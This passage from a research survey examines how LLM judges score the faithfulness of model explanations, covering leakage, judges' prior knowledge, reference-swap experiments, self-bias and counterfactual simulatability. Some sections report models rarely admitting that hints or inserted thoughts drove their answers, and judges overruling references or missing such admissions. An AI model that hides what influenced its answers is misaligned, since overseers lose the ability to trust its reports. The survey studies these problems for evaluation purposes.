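Pruthi and colleagues remove leakage by letting the judge study explanations beforehand and then taking them away. Their judge is a "student" model that learns to imitate the target model, or "teacher." They compare the student to an applicant who studies a university's past admission decisions. If the committee includes its reasons, the applicant should get better at predicting future decisions. A reason that only repeats the decision ("we received far too many applications") doesn't help the applicant predict the next one.

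In the main experiments, the teacher classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its explanations are highlighted words. One student learns from reviews and the teacher's verdicts, and another also gets the highlights. Both then predict the teacher's verdicts on new reviews without highlights, and the difference in their accuracy is the value of the explanations. The second student can learn either to direct its attention to the highlighted words or to predict the highlights as an extra task.

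Guiding the student's attention with human highlights raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% when it learned from human verdicts on 600 reviews, and from 81.1% to 84.0% with 1,200 reviews. The researchers then tried to cheat with a code that highlighted the first tenth of a review's words if the teacher's verdict was positive and the next tenth if it was negative. This code would get perfect scores in a test that supplies explanations, but here it lowered the accuracy of a student based on BERT, a pretrained model, from 91.5% to 82.8%.

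One student, a BiLSTM (an older type of network), did score higher with the code, rising from 71.1% to 77.4% accuracy. Random highlights raised its accuracy to 75.8%, so most of the improvement probably came from having an extra task to learn.

This method deals well with leakage but only partly with prior knowledge. Both students start with the same knowledge, so comparing them removes what they could do without explanations. But a knowledgeable student has little room to improve. The BERT student already matched the teacher on 91.5% of reviews, so it could gain at most 8.5 points. The ranking of explanation methods also depended on the student and how it learned, with an average rank correlation of 0.52 across 21 comparisons.

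In a test with people, Pruthi and colleagues balanced the reviews between those the teacher had judged correctly and those it had judged incorrectly, as Hase and Bansal had done. Thirty crowd workers each studied 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the teacher's verdicts on 20 more. Workers who had seen random highlights scored 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for those who had seen highlights from two real methods. None of the differences was statistically significant.

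The method can grade a collection of explanations but not an individual one. It also suits highlights better than sentences, which often concern only one question.

### Comparing with an empty explanation

*REV* uses a different baseline, a sentence that merely joins the question and the answer, and measures how much an explanation adds to it. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, that sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

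The measure builds on a theory of information that takes the reader into account. In Claude Shannon's theory, a text is informative about an answer if the two are statistically related, however hard the relation is to work out, so an encrypted explanation is as informative as a readable one. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines V-information, which counts only what a given family of models, V, can extract. It therefore depends on the observer's modeling power and computing limits. Computation, such as decrypting a text, can create V-information, whereas in Shannon's theory processing a text can never add information.

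Let Y be the answer, R the explanation and B what the reader already has. The remaining uncertainty about the answer is

H(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log P(Y | B) that a model in V can reach

and the conditional V-information in the explanation is the amount by which it reduces that uncertainty:

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B)

In *REV*, B is the empty explanation. The researchers train one T5-Large model to predict the answer from B and another to predict it from B and R together. The score for an item is the difference in log probability:

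REV = log P(answer | explanation, empty explanation) − log P(answer | empty explanation)

A positive score means the explanation adds support for the answer. A score near zero means it adds none, and a negative score means it favors a different answer.

Probabilities give a finer measure than counts of correct predictions. On 250 explanations that GPT-3 wrote for CommonsenseQA answers, LAS-style item scores were zero for 56% of them. A zero leaves it unclear whether the explanation was useless or the judge had already guessed the answer. REV, which uses probabilities, agreed with crowd workers 80% of the time on whether an explanation supported the answer. On ECQA, a set of fuller human explanations for CommonsenseQA, LAS gave high scores to empty explanations, while REV scored them low by design.

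Jiang and colleagues object that the empty explanation used as a baseline already contains the answer, so there may be little uncertainty left for a real explanation to reduce. Human explanations scored only 0.075 on SNLI, compared with 0.794 on ECQA. *REV* attributes the low SNLI scores to formulaic explanations, but a baseline that contains the answer could also produce them.

On CommonsenseQA, the judge gets the joined sentence without the list of options, so it has to identify which words are the answer. An explanation may help just by repeating the right words. Jiang and colleagues found that restating the question scored 0.436, perhaps because the restatement shows which words are not the answer. In *REV*'s examples, the nonsensical sentence "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43 on a question about where to put a car near a house, and the human explanation scored 0.48.

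Because both models see the answer, a judge doesn't benefit from being able to guess it. REV therefore removes more of the effect of knowing the answer beforehand than LAS does, but it no longer tests whether anybody could predict the target model. It also doesn't remove the effect of knowledge that an explanation triggers, since the empty explanation may not trigger the same knowledge. The baseline that Hase and Potts use also reveals the target model's original answer, but it still tests prediction because it alters the question.

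### Taking away the judge's knowledge

Chan and colleagues deal with prior knowledge more directly, by using a judge that has not learned from a large body of text. To compare it with ordinary judges, they propose three tests for scores based on simulatability. Since nobody knows what score an ordinary explanation deserves, the tests mostly use the target model's answer itself as the explanation:

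- The answer should score higher than any other explanation.
- Rewording the answer should not change the score, but replacing it with a different answer should.
- The score should be about the same whether the target model was right or wrong.

The tests were run on two judges, a pretrained T5 and a model that starts from random values and learns only from the target model's answers in the task. On SNLI, seeing the answer raised the pretrained judge's accuracy by 9.10 points and the other judge's by 54.77. The second judge must therefore have been right at most 45.23% of the time without seeing the answer, while the pretrained judge presumably knew most of the answers already.

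The clearest evidence of contamination comes from comparing questions the target model got right with those it got wrong. The pretrained judge's gain from seeing the answer differed by 32.97 points between the two groups, compared with 1.85 points for the judge without pretraining. The answer gave equally complete information in both groups, but how much it helped the pretrained judge depended on whether the target model was right, as one would expect if that judge already knew the right answers.

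The results on CommonsenseQA are less one-sided. Pretraining still made the score depend much more on whether the target model was right, with differences of 23 to 25 points, compared with 5 to 6 without it. But the gains from seeing the answer were fairly similar, at 18.60 and 23.83 points on one version of the data and 22.17 and 23.48 on the other. The judge without pretraining was also less sensitive to a change of answer than a pretrained judge that had learned from the correct answers.

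Using a judge without pretraining removes its prior knowledge, but also most of its ability to understand text. Such a judge can learn to use a bare answer as an explanation by copying it. To follow the facts about Chuck Norris, it must interpret the words and infer that a particular person can do what people in general can do. It can learn this only from the task's training data, so good results with bare answers do not show that it can grade arguments. Removing pretraining also does nothing about leakage, and the first test requires the top score for an explanation that states the answer and gives no reason. Chan and colleagues say their method can be combined with LAS, and they acknowledge that the answer reveals very little about how a model reasoned.

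They also tried to stop people from using their knowledge by moving every letter one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Five people predicted answers to 50 CommonsenseQA questions in plain English and in this cipher. With the cipher, their confidence from the question alone fell from 2.94 to 1.13 on a four-point scale, and the gain from seeing the answer rose from 51.6 to 71.6 points. A current language model can decode the cipher, so it would not have the same effect on the model.

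### Removing the words that give the answer away

Jiang and colleagues try to remove leakage from the explanation and keep the rest. Their method, RORA, has four steps:

1. A very small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers measure how much each word contributes to its predictions and mark the words with the most influence. They want a small model because it is too weak to follow an argument, so it has to rely on giveaway words.
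2. A T5 model rewrites the marked words to suit each possible answer. This produces copies of the data in which the giveaway words no longer match the correct answer.
3. The judge trains on all the copies, with a penalty if its best way of predicting differs from one copy to another. This "invariant" training discourages it from relying on the words that vary.
4. The score is the average log probability of the correct answer given the question and explanation, minus the same quantity for a model that sees only the question.

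Deleting the giveaway words would not work. In English, a gap before the main verb often shows that the missing word was "not", and in the researchers' early trials, models learned to exploit such clues.

They tested the method on StrategyQA, the collection of yes/no questions that includes the one about Aristotle's laptop. The human explanations there are lists of relevant facts. A good measure should give the facts about the same score with or without the answer attached, and a much lower score to the two kinds of explanation that contain no new facts:

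| Measure | Facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer joined | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA, T5-Base judge | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA, DeBERTa judge | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| T5-Base judge without the leakage steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

Scores are comparable only within a row. RORA gives the expected order with both judges. LAS scores the joined question and answer higher than the facts, and there is no LAS score in the two columns where every explanation leaks. On ECQA, LAS gives 0.506 to the answer alone and 0.365 to the human explanation.

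RORA handles leakage better than LAS. Its leak-detecting model has little knowledge, so it should flag an explanation that states the answer but not an argument that only an informed reader can complete. LAS puts both in the same group when the judge is strong.

The method does not remove the effect of the judge's prior knowledge, however. The facts scored more than three times as high with DeBERTa, a larger and more capable judge, as with T5-Base, while empty explanations still scored near zero. The two judges were trained slightly differently, which may account for some of the gap. But Jiang and colleagues say the explanations made of facts contain the essential information without spelling out each step of reasoning. A more capable judge can supply the missing steps, so the explanation gets credit for reasoning it does not contain.

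They also asked crowd workers how much each explanation added beyond the question and answer. For explanations from four language models, RORA scores correlated at 0.36 with these ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. This supports RORA as a measure of new content, which is what the workers rated. It provides little evidence about faithfulness, since the researchers gave the language models the answers to explain. Those answers were correct, so the experiment also didn't include cases in which a well-informed judge would have expected a different answer. RORA does not check whether an explanation is true, and it needs a sizable data set to train its models, so it is unsuitable for grading one explanation at a time.

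### Questioning the target model directly

Sia and colleagues avoid using a judge. They note that if a faithfulness score depends on an outside model, the same explanation from the same target model can get different scores. Their test turns the explanation into a new question for the target model. Suppose the model accepts the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl" as a description of a photograph, and its explanation is that the dog is an animal. If the explanation is consistent with the model's behavior, the model should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl".

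On this measure, explanations written from the photograph, sentence and answer scored 0.126, and those written from the answer alone scored −0.245. LAS got this order wrong. But the test works only for tasks about whether one statement follows from another. It also relies on a language model to rewrite the sentences, so rewriting mistakes can lower a good explanation's score.

The target model's prior knowledge can also distort this test. Any competent target model has learned that dogs are animals, so it will probably pass even if that fact played no part in its answer. Removing the judge does not help when the explanation is a general truth that the target model's answers would fit anyway.

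### Is a score always relative to an audience?

A defender of LAS could accept that scores depend on the judge but deny that this is a fault, because every reader has some prior knowledge. Even the facts about Chuck Norris help only someone who knows what riding is, and an expert may learn nothing from an explanation that enlightens a beginner. V-information is defined relative to a family of models, so the amount of information changes with the family. Pruthi and colleagues similarly note that people's preconceptions may affect their predictions in different ways.

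The objection is right about usefulness. If an explanation is meant to help nurses predict what a diagnostic model will do, a good judge knows roughly what nurses know, and anyone who reports the score should name the judge. Choosing such a judge requires evidence, because a convenient model may be a poor stand-in for people. T5 agreed only weakly with the LAS researchers on individual items.

The objection fails for faithfulness, because whether a particular fact led the target model to its answer does not depend on who reads the explanation. When a better-informed judge fills in a vague cue, the cue becomes more useful to that judge but no more faithful. If this raises the score, an overseer could mistake the increase for evidence about the target model when it is evidence about the judge.

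Variation in scores would matter less if all judges ranked explanations in the same order, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In *REV*, four models ranked four sources of explanations in the same order, though all of them had learned from the same examples. The student models of Pruthi and colleagues agreed only moderately. Hase and colleagues found a higher LAS for human explanations than for those of ST-RE when T5 was the judge. With RoBERTa the order was reversed, although the difference was well within the margin of error.

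A test can be fair even if the judge has prior knowledge. Knowledge of language and everyday facts lets a judge understand an explanation. Knowledge is harmful when it lets the judge predict the target model's answer without learning anything about that model. These two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate inside a judge, as the attempt to do without pretraining shows, but evaluators can choose questions where the second kind doesn't help. For example, a judge may understand every word of a question and still be unable to predict what a model with an unusual rule will answer. Where such questions are not available, the judge can also read a substitute explanation, written by a different model that gave the same answer. If the substitute triggers the same knowledge, subtracting its score removes credit that the LAS baseline leaves in.

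## Do judges follow what they are shown or what they already believe?

A judge that is certain Aristotle owned no computer might reject a faithful explanation of why a target model said he did. The closest large experiment tests a simpler task, grading answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. The judge still only has to check whether the two answers match, but the reference now contradicts what it believes.

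### Swapping the reference answer

The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open and PopQA, which cover general knowledge, and 1,000 from SciQ, which covers science. They took another 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

They swapped references in two main ways. For a random swap, they drew another answer of the same type from the same collection. A question about the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup then has the reference "Joyce John II", who was not a footballer, in place of Gianluigi Buffon. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The researchers kept only swaps that contradicted the judges' own beliefs. They also had GPT-4o write a full-sentence candidate to go with each reference, which gives four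 pairings:

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct |
| Swapped | Original | Incorrect |

Their main measure compares a judge's accuracy on the top two rows with its accuracy on the bottom two:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that grades only by the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and relies on its own correct knowledge gets nearly everything right in the top two rows and nearly everything wrong in the bottom two, so its gap is close to 100 points.

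Random swaps on SciQ caused the largest drops. The last two columns split the swapped-reference result into its two pairings:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepts the false answer that matches | Rejects the true answer that doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
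| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

(The last two columns should average to the swapped-reference accuracy. For the larger reasoning model, the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent.)

GPT-4o's errors were systematic, though its 49.8% looks like guessing. It usually rejected true answers that didn't match the reference, which was correct, but it also rejected 86% of the false answers that did match. It behaved as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. The small reasoning model made the opposite mistake. It accepted nearly all the false answers that matched, but also 76% of the true answers that didn't, as if an answer only had to match or be true.

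Other collections produced smaller drops. GPT-4o lost 27.1 points to random swaps on PopQA, where many "who" questions still make sense with the wrong name as the answer. Plausible swaps caused smaller drops than random ones, and GPT-4o lost 22.0 points to them on SciQ. Larger models were not always less affected. Without reasoning, Qwen-3-30B had a larger gap on SciQ than the 4B model of the same series (49.3 points against 44.3).

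### Is prior knowledge the cause?

Many random swaps are absurd, and a judge might reasonably treat them as clerical errors. Lee and colleagues therefore tried swaps that agreed with the judge. They asked each judge the questions directly, and where its answer differed from the original reference, they made that answer the new reference. On NQ-Open the gap almost disappeared, so the judges can evidently follow a changed reference when it matches their own answers.

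This test removes absurdity as well as conflict, because a judge's own answer is sensible. But GPT-4o still lost 13.0 points on NQ-Open when the swapped answers were plausible, so absurdity probably makes the conflict worse without being the whole cause.

In two further comparisons, the gap was also larger where the judge probably had firmer beliefs. The researchers replaced people's names with either very famous or very obscure ones, chosen by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. For every judge compared, famous names caused the larger gap. Naming Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man contradicts much more of what a judge has learned than naming an obscure person does. FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer changes, and the gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for permanent ones. A judge has less reason to be sure of a fact that may have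 changed since its training.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

Lee and colleagues tried four remedies, all on GPT-4o. These are the accuracy gaps in percentage points:

| Prompt | SciQ, random swaps | SciQ, plausible swaps | PopQA, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Direct instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
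| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 |

The direct instruction is that the judge must not override the reference, even though it "may differ from your own knowledge." This helped in every condition, but most of the gap remained. Similar instructions are in practical use, such as the one in the *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) grading prompt not to rely on external knowledge. On this evidence, such an instruction is worth including, but the judge's own knowledge still affects its grades.

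Worked examples hardly helped, even though they included the Joyce John II case with the right verdict. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on all four collections, but raised it for random swaps on three of them, most sharply on SciQ. In one case, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate was therefore incorrect.

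The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had overruled the reference based on its own knowledge. Because the researchers selected these cases for the error, the result shows how reasoning goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The choice among ordinary grading prompts mattered as much as any remedy. GPT-4o's gap for random swaps on SciQ was 74.3 points with a prompt from earlier research and 48.7 points with the standard prompt.

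### Do newer judges resist?

GPT-5 is the exception among the thirteen judges. Its gap never exceeded 2.8 points on any collection with either kind of swap, while GPT-4.1, released four months earlier, lost 41.1 points on SciQ. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to explain part of this, since it cut Qwen-3-30B's gap from 49.3 points to 13.8. But the 4B reasoning model still lost 40.0 points, so reasoning helps a small judge much less.

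This is good evidence that a capable judge can follow a plainly stated reference over its own beliefs, but it comes from one model on a very easy task. Later experiments test related abilities, with mixed results, but none repeats the swaps with newer judges.

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen judges to classify requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The judges included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both newer than GPT-5. When the researchers changed the policy, for instance to make any mention of sexual content unsafe and any mention of self-harm safe, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Removing the policy barely affected their accuracy under the original one, so a judge could appear to follow the policy without having read it.

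Most of the judges could apply an absurd policy under which only ball sports are unsafe, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the result. When the researchers kept the changed policies but relabeled the classes from "safe" and "unsafe" to "1" and "2", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The word "unsafe" apparently prompted them to use a boundary they had learned in training. Because that boundary is a standard of conduct rather than a fact about the world, and developers may want it to be hard to change, the experiment is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge.

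Their other experiment, which is closer to Lee's, gave judges definitions of slang and events from after July 2024. This raised the judges' F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. Explanations of regional terms that most judges already knew did not consistently help. As with the fast-changing facts in FreshQA, judges used what they were shown mainly when they knew little themselves.

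This may also explain a result that seems to contradict Lee's. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, had four judges check values that an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the ID number of a rental car. All four scored a correct value above a wrong one at least 92% of the time. That rate fell to between 40% and 49%, where 50% is chance, when the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view. The judges have no prior beliefs about the ID of a particular rental car, so they follow the visible text.

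Even so, showing judges the information was not always enough. Judges accepted a correct value less often when it was a default in the tool's documentation than when the user had mentioned it. Restating the default changed acceptance by at most about 6 points, but adding a note to explain why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%. Judges followed an explicit conclusion more readily than facts they had to reason from.

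*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that, on claims for which the evidence was divided, two recent models often ruled for one side despite listing evidence for the other. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed opposing evidence in 18 of its 27 one-sided rulings, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. A tendency toward definite verdicts could cause this without any prior belief about the claims.

Other evidence suggests that judges follow what they are shown. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), models wrote sentences from factual, fictional and counterfactual data. The judges did not penalize sentences they took to be counterfactual more than human annotators did. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold and found that what a judge was shown mattered more than which judge was used.

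In everyday grading, a judge's own knowledge seldom conflicts with the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) manually checked 30 Gemini-2.5-Flash verdicts and found one error, in which the judge relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. Such a check suggests that the judge grades ordinary answers reliably, but it includes too few conflicts to show how the judge handles them.

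### From answers to explanations

Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, and their judges read no explanations. Grading explanations should be easier in some ways. A judge that predicts a target model's output does not have to call a falsehood "correct", because its task is to identify what the model said. An explanation can also help the judge understand a mistake. The answer "Joyce John II" comes with no reason, but a judge who reads that the model took "laptop" to mean a writing board can see how the model arrived at "yes".

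Other differences should make explanations harder to grade. The reference in Lee's experiment states the answer outright, while an explanation often leaves the judge to work out what follows from it. If judges fail to match two explicit answers when they disagree with both, they may find it at least as hard to follow a chain of reasoning to a conclusion they reject. The percentages from Lee's experiment therefore don't apply directly to the grading of explanations.

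The conflict did the most damage on settled, well-known facts. The same is probably true when judges grade explanations, and such facts are common in the tests researchers use for explanations. Both patterns of error also have counterparts there. A judge that, like GPT-4o, requires an answer to both match the reference and be true would deny credit to a faithful explanation of a mistake. If a judge accepts either one, it would credit an explanation that supports a true answer even when the target model gave a different answer. To test this directly, researchers could keep Lee's swaps and replace each reference with an explanation that supports the wrong answer.

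### Asking what "most likely caused" an output

Some rubrics force the judge to rely on its own expectations. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of explaining a model's errors. Each method's findings were turned into a short text, which a judge scored from 0 to 10 for faithfulness. The judge had to decide whether the explanation described what "most likely caused" the output. Four points were for citing the relevant parts of the input, four for describing a plausible internal mechanism, and two for being specific and consistent.

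The judge receives the input, the output and the explanation. It does not see the target model's internal activity or its answers to related questions, so it can only compare the explanation with its own beliefs about why a language model would give such an answer. Bhatia and colleagues also describe giving the judge the correct answer and asking whether the explanation names the cue that should have determined it. But that cue may have had no effect on the target model.

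In one of their examples, the prompt states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra and asks whether the capital is named Canberra. The model answered "No", and the explanation appealed to real-world geography. The judge gave the explanation 2.15 out of 10 and people gave it 3.30. It scored low for ignoring the stated renaming, but a model that had followed the renaming would have answered "Yes". Real-world geography is the most obvious reason for "No", so the low-scoring explanation may be faithful.

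That inference is also only an expectation about how models behave. It would be better to test the behavior by asking the same model, with the same renaming, whether the capital is named N'Djamena. A "Yes" would support the explanation, regardless of what a reader finds plausible.

To validate the scores, Bhatia and colleagues had five models rate 100 explanations. The models agreed closely (kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and their average rating correlated with the metric at 0.92. But none of the five had access to the cause either, and models with similar knowledge can agree on the same wrong explanation. A small, informal human study has the same limitation. Bhatia and colleagues' proposed method scored 0.71 on average, against 0.59 for the best alternative. This shows that its explanations fit the judge's expectations better, but not that they are more faithful.

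### Judges that look for an admitted hint

Researchers can avoid guessing what caused a model's answer by supplying the cause themselves. They add a hint to a question, like the Stanford professor's opinion that Hase and Potts used, and select the cases where the target model switches to the hinted answer. The judge then only has to check whether the model's reasoning cites the hint as an influence, without inferring the cause itself.

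Even this is harder than it looks. A model may repeat a hint in order to reject it, or mention it while reasoning independently. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, gpt-oss-20b, against their own reading of 100 cases and found 80% agreement. Its precision was only 36% and its recall 31%. These rates imply the following counts, shown with those for a GPT-4o judge on the same cases and for an imaginary judge that never finds an admission:

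| | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Always answers "not admitted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions found, out of 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 84 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with people | 80% | 87% | 84% |

The judge with 80% agreement did worse than a baseline that never read the text. GPT-4o beat that baseline by three points but found only a quarter of the admissions. A judge can still get the overall rate about right. For example, gpt-oss-20b reported 14 admissions where people found 16, although nine of the 14 were wrong. Such a judge may be adequate for estimating how often a model admits to using hints, but it is unreliable for judging any single explanation. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons on cases whose reasoning never mentioned the hint and found the same trends.

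They also dispute what a missing admission means, arguing that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without misdescribing the reasoning it does include. When they sampled one model's reasoning 16 times per question, the chance of at least one admission of the professor's hint rose to nearly 90%. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted thoughts into models' reasoning to change their answers. For example, while a model was working on a list of the century's five greatest scientists, they inserted the thought that it must avoid Einstein because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, these thoughts cut the share of lists with the expected name from over 99% to between 8% and 26%, depending on the model. The researchers then asked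 the models why the name was missing. Their judge counted an answer as an admission only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision.

The three models acknowledged the influence of the inserted thought in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. The other answers gave reasons such as a diversity of fields. A rubric judge that had not been shown the inserted thought might well give such an answer high marks, because it is what one would expect from a model. Hao and colleagues report high agreement between their judge and people, but because acknowledgments were so rare, the share of real ones that the judge detected would be more informative.

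### When the judge and the target model are related

A judge's expectations are most likely to match those of a model with similar training. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured how far judges favor their own outputs and those of related models. Nine models each answered 596 prompts and then graded all 5,364 answers, which people graded as well. The human grades matter because a judge may rate its own answers highly for the good reason that they are better. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation:

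judge's score = judge's general leniency + (sensitivity × human score) + self-bias + family bias

The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term applies only when another model from the judge's family wrote it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers, and GPT and Claude judges favored their families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1, but about as large as the difference between the two leading models. All three human raters agreed 81% of the time. Any remaining subjectivity in their grades could inflate the bias estimates, though using judges from other families as the standard gave similar results.

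Shared knowledge probably contributes to self-bias. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was unusually large on the criterion that covers factual accuracy, which is consistent with judges missing errors they would make themselves. Shared style may also contribute. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to who wrote it. Either cause is a reason to avoid grading explanations with a judge from the target model's family.

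Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several families when human grades are unavailable. That should reduce favoritism, but it can't remove beliefs the families share. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined judges from four laboratories on general-knowledge questions. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

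Their experiments also show how such a shared doubt affects training. They rewarded small models for giving answers that a judge accepted and for saying "I don't know" when unsure. The strict setting required the judge to give an answer over a 98% chance of being correct, and one judge gave "Rome" only 96% as the capital of the Roman Republic. Among 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the capitals of twelve former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model declined to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers and caused nearly the same loss of correct answers.

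Pres and colleagues already use a judge's scores to train models to explain themselves. If judges from every model family rated a certain kind of explanation as implausible, such as one saying that the model followed a silly rule, similar training could teach a model to stop giving that kind of explanation, even when it was true.

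## How much do explanations help judges predict current models?

In the 2020 experiments, judges predicted the same answer that the explanation was about, so an explanation could help just by stating that answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, objected to this leakage and pointed out that nobody can get to know a model by reading a new explanation for every input. They therefore had judges predict the model's answers to counterfactual questions, in a test they call counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. An explanation that only repeated the answer about eagles would help much less with that prediction.

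GPT-4, for example, answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco rarely eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca, it answered "no". The explanation is coherent, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" to the second question.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions. Crowd workers decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions where it did not. On the remaining yes/no questions, the workers' inferences matched the model's answers 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the model and the type of explanation. This match rate was almost uncorrelated (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations.

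When Chen and colleagues forced a model to argue for the answer it had not chosen, the match between the workers' predictions and the model's answers fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. That is worse than chance, so the workers must have been following the explanations rather than their own knowledge. But the study did not measure how well people predict without an explanation, so the scores of around 80% include predictions the workers could have got right without one.

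Answering a new question also depends on facts that the explanation doesn't state. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation says that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader would infer that the model thinks pigs can use them, but a model that believed pigs were not omnivores could answer "no" without contradicting itself. The researchers told workers to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because checking what the model believes each time would take too long.

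The hummingbird example from Mayne and colleagues has the same problem, because a distant follow-up question depended on the weight of a dollar bill. A judge can use its own knowledge of the weight to predict the answer without the explanation. If the target model's figure for the weight is wrong, the judge will predict incorrectly even with a perfect explanation.

### Small changes to real records

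Mayne and colleagues avoid distant questions by drawing them from tables of real records. A typical question describes a patient's age, chest pain and test results and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The counterfactual question describes another patient from the same table who differs in at most two features. Using real records also rules out impossible cases, such as a company executive on an entry-level salary.

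Six of the seven datasets are tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and staff turnover. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset and tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five models as judges.

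The judge sees the original question, the target model's answer and the new question. It predicts the model's answer to the new question once without the explanation and once with it. Because the judge sees the original answer both times, an explanation gets no credit for restating it.

The tables also make knowing the right answers less useful to a judge. Only about 58% of the target models' answers matched the recorded outcomes, so a judge that knew every patient's diagnosis would still predict the models badly. Knowing how language models usually answer such questions can still help, and the tables do not remove that kind of prior knowledge.

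The researchers report the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to 87%, they add 7 of the 20 percentage points available, so NSG is 35%. An increase from 60% to 74% also gives an NSG of 35%, although the gain in percentage points is twice as large.

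Here are the results for seven of the target models, averaged over the judges. The last column is the share of cases in which all five judges predicted wrongly after reading the explanation:

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five judges wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
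| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
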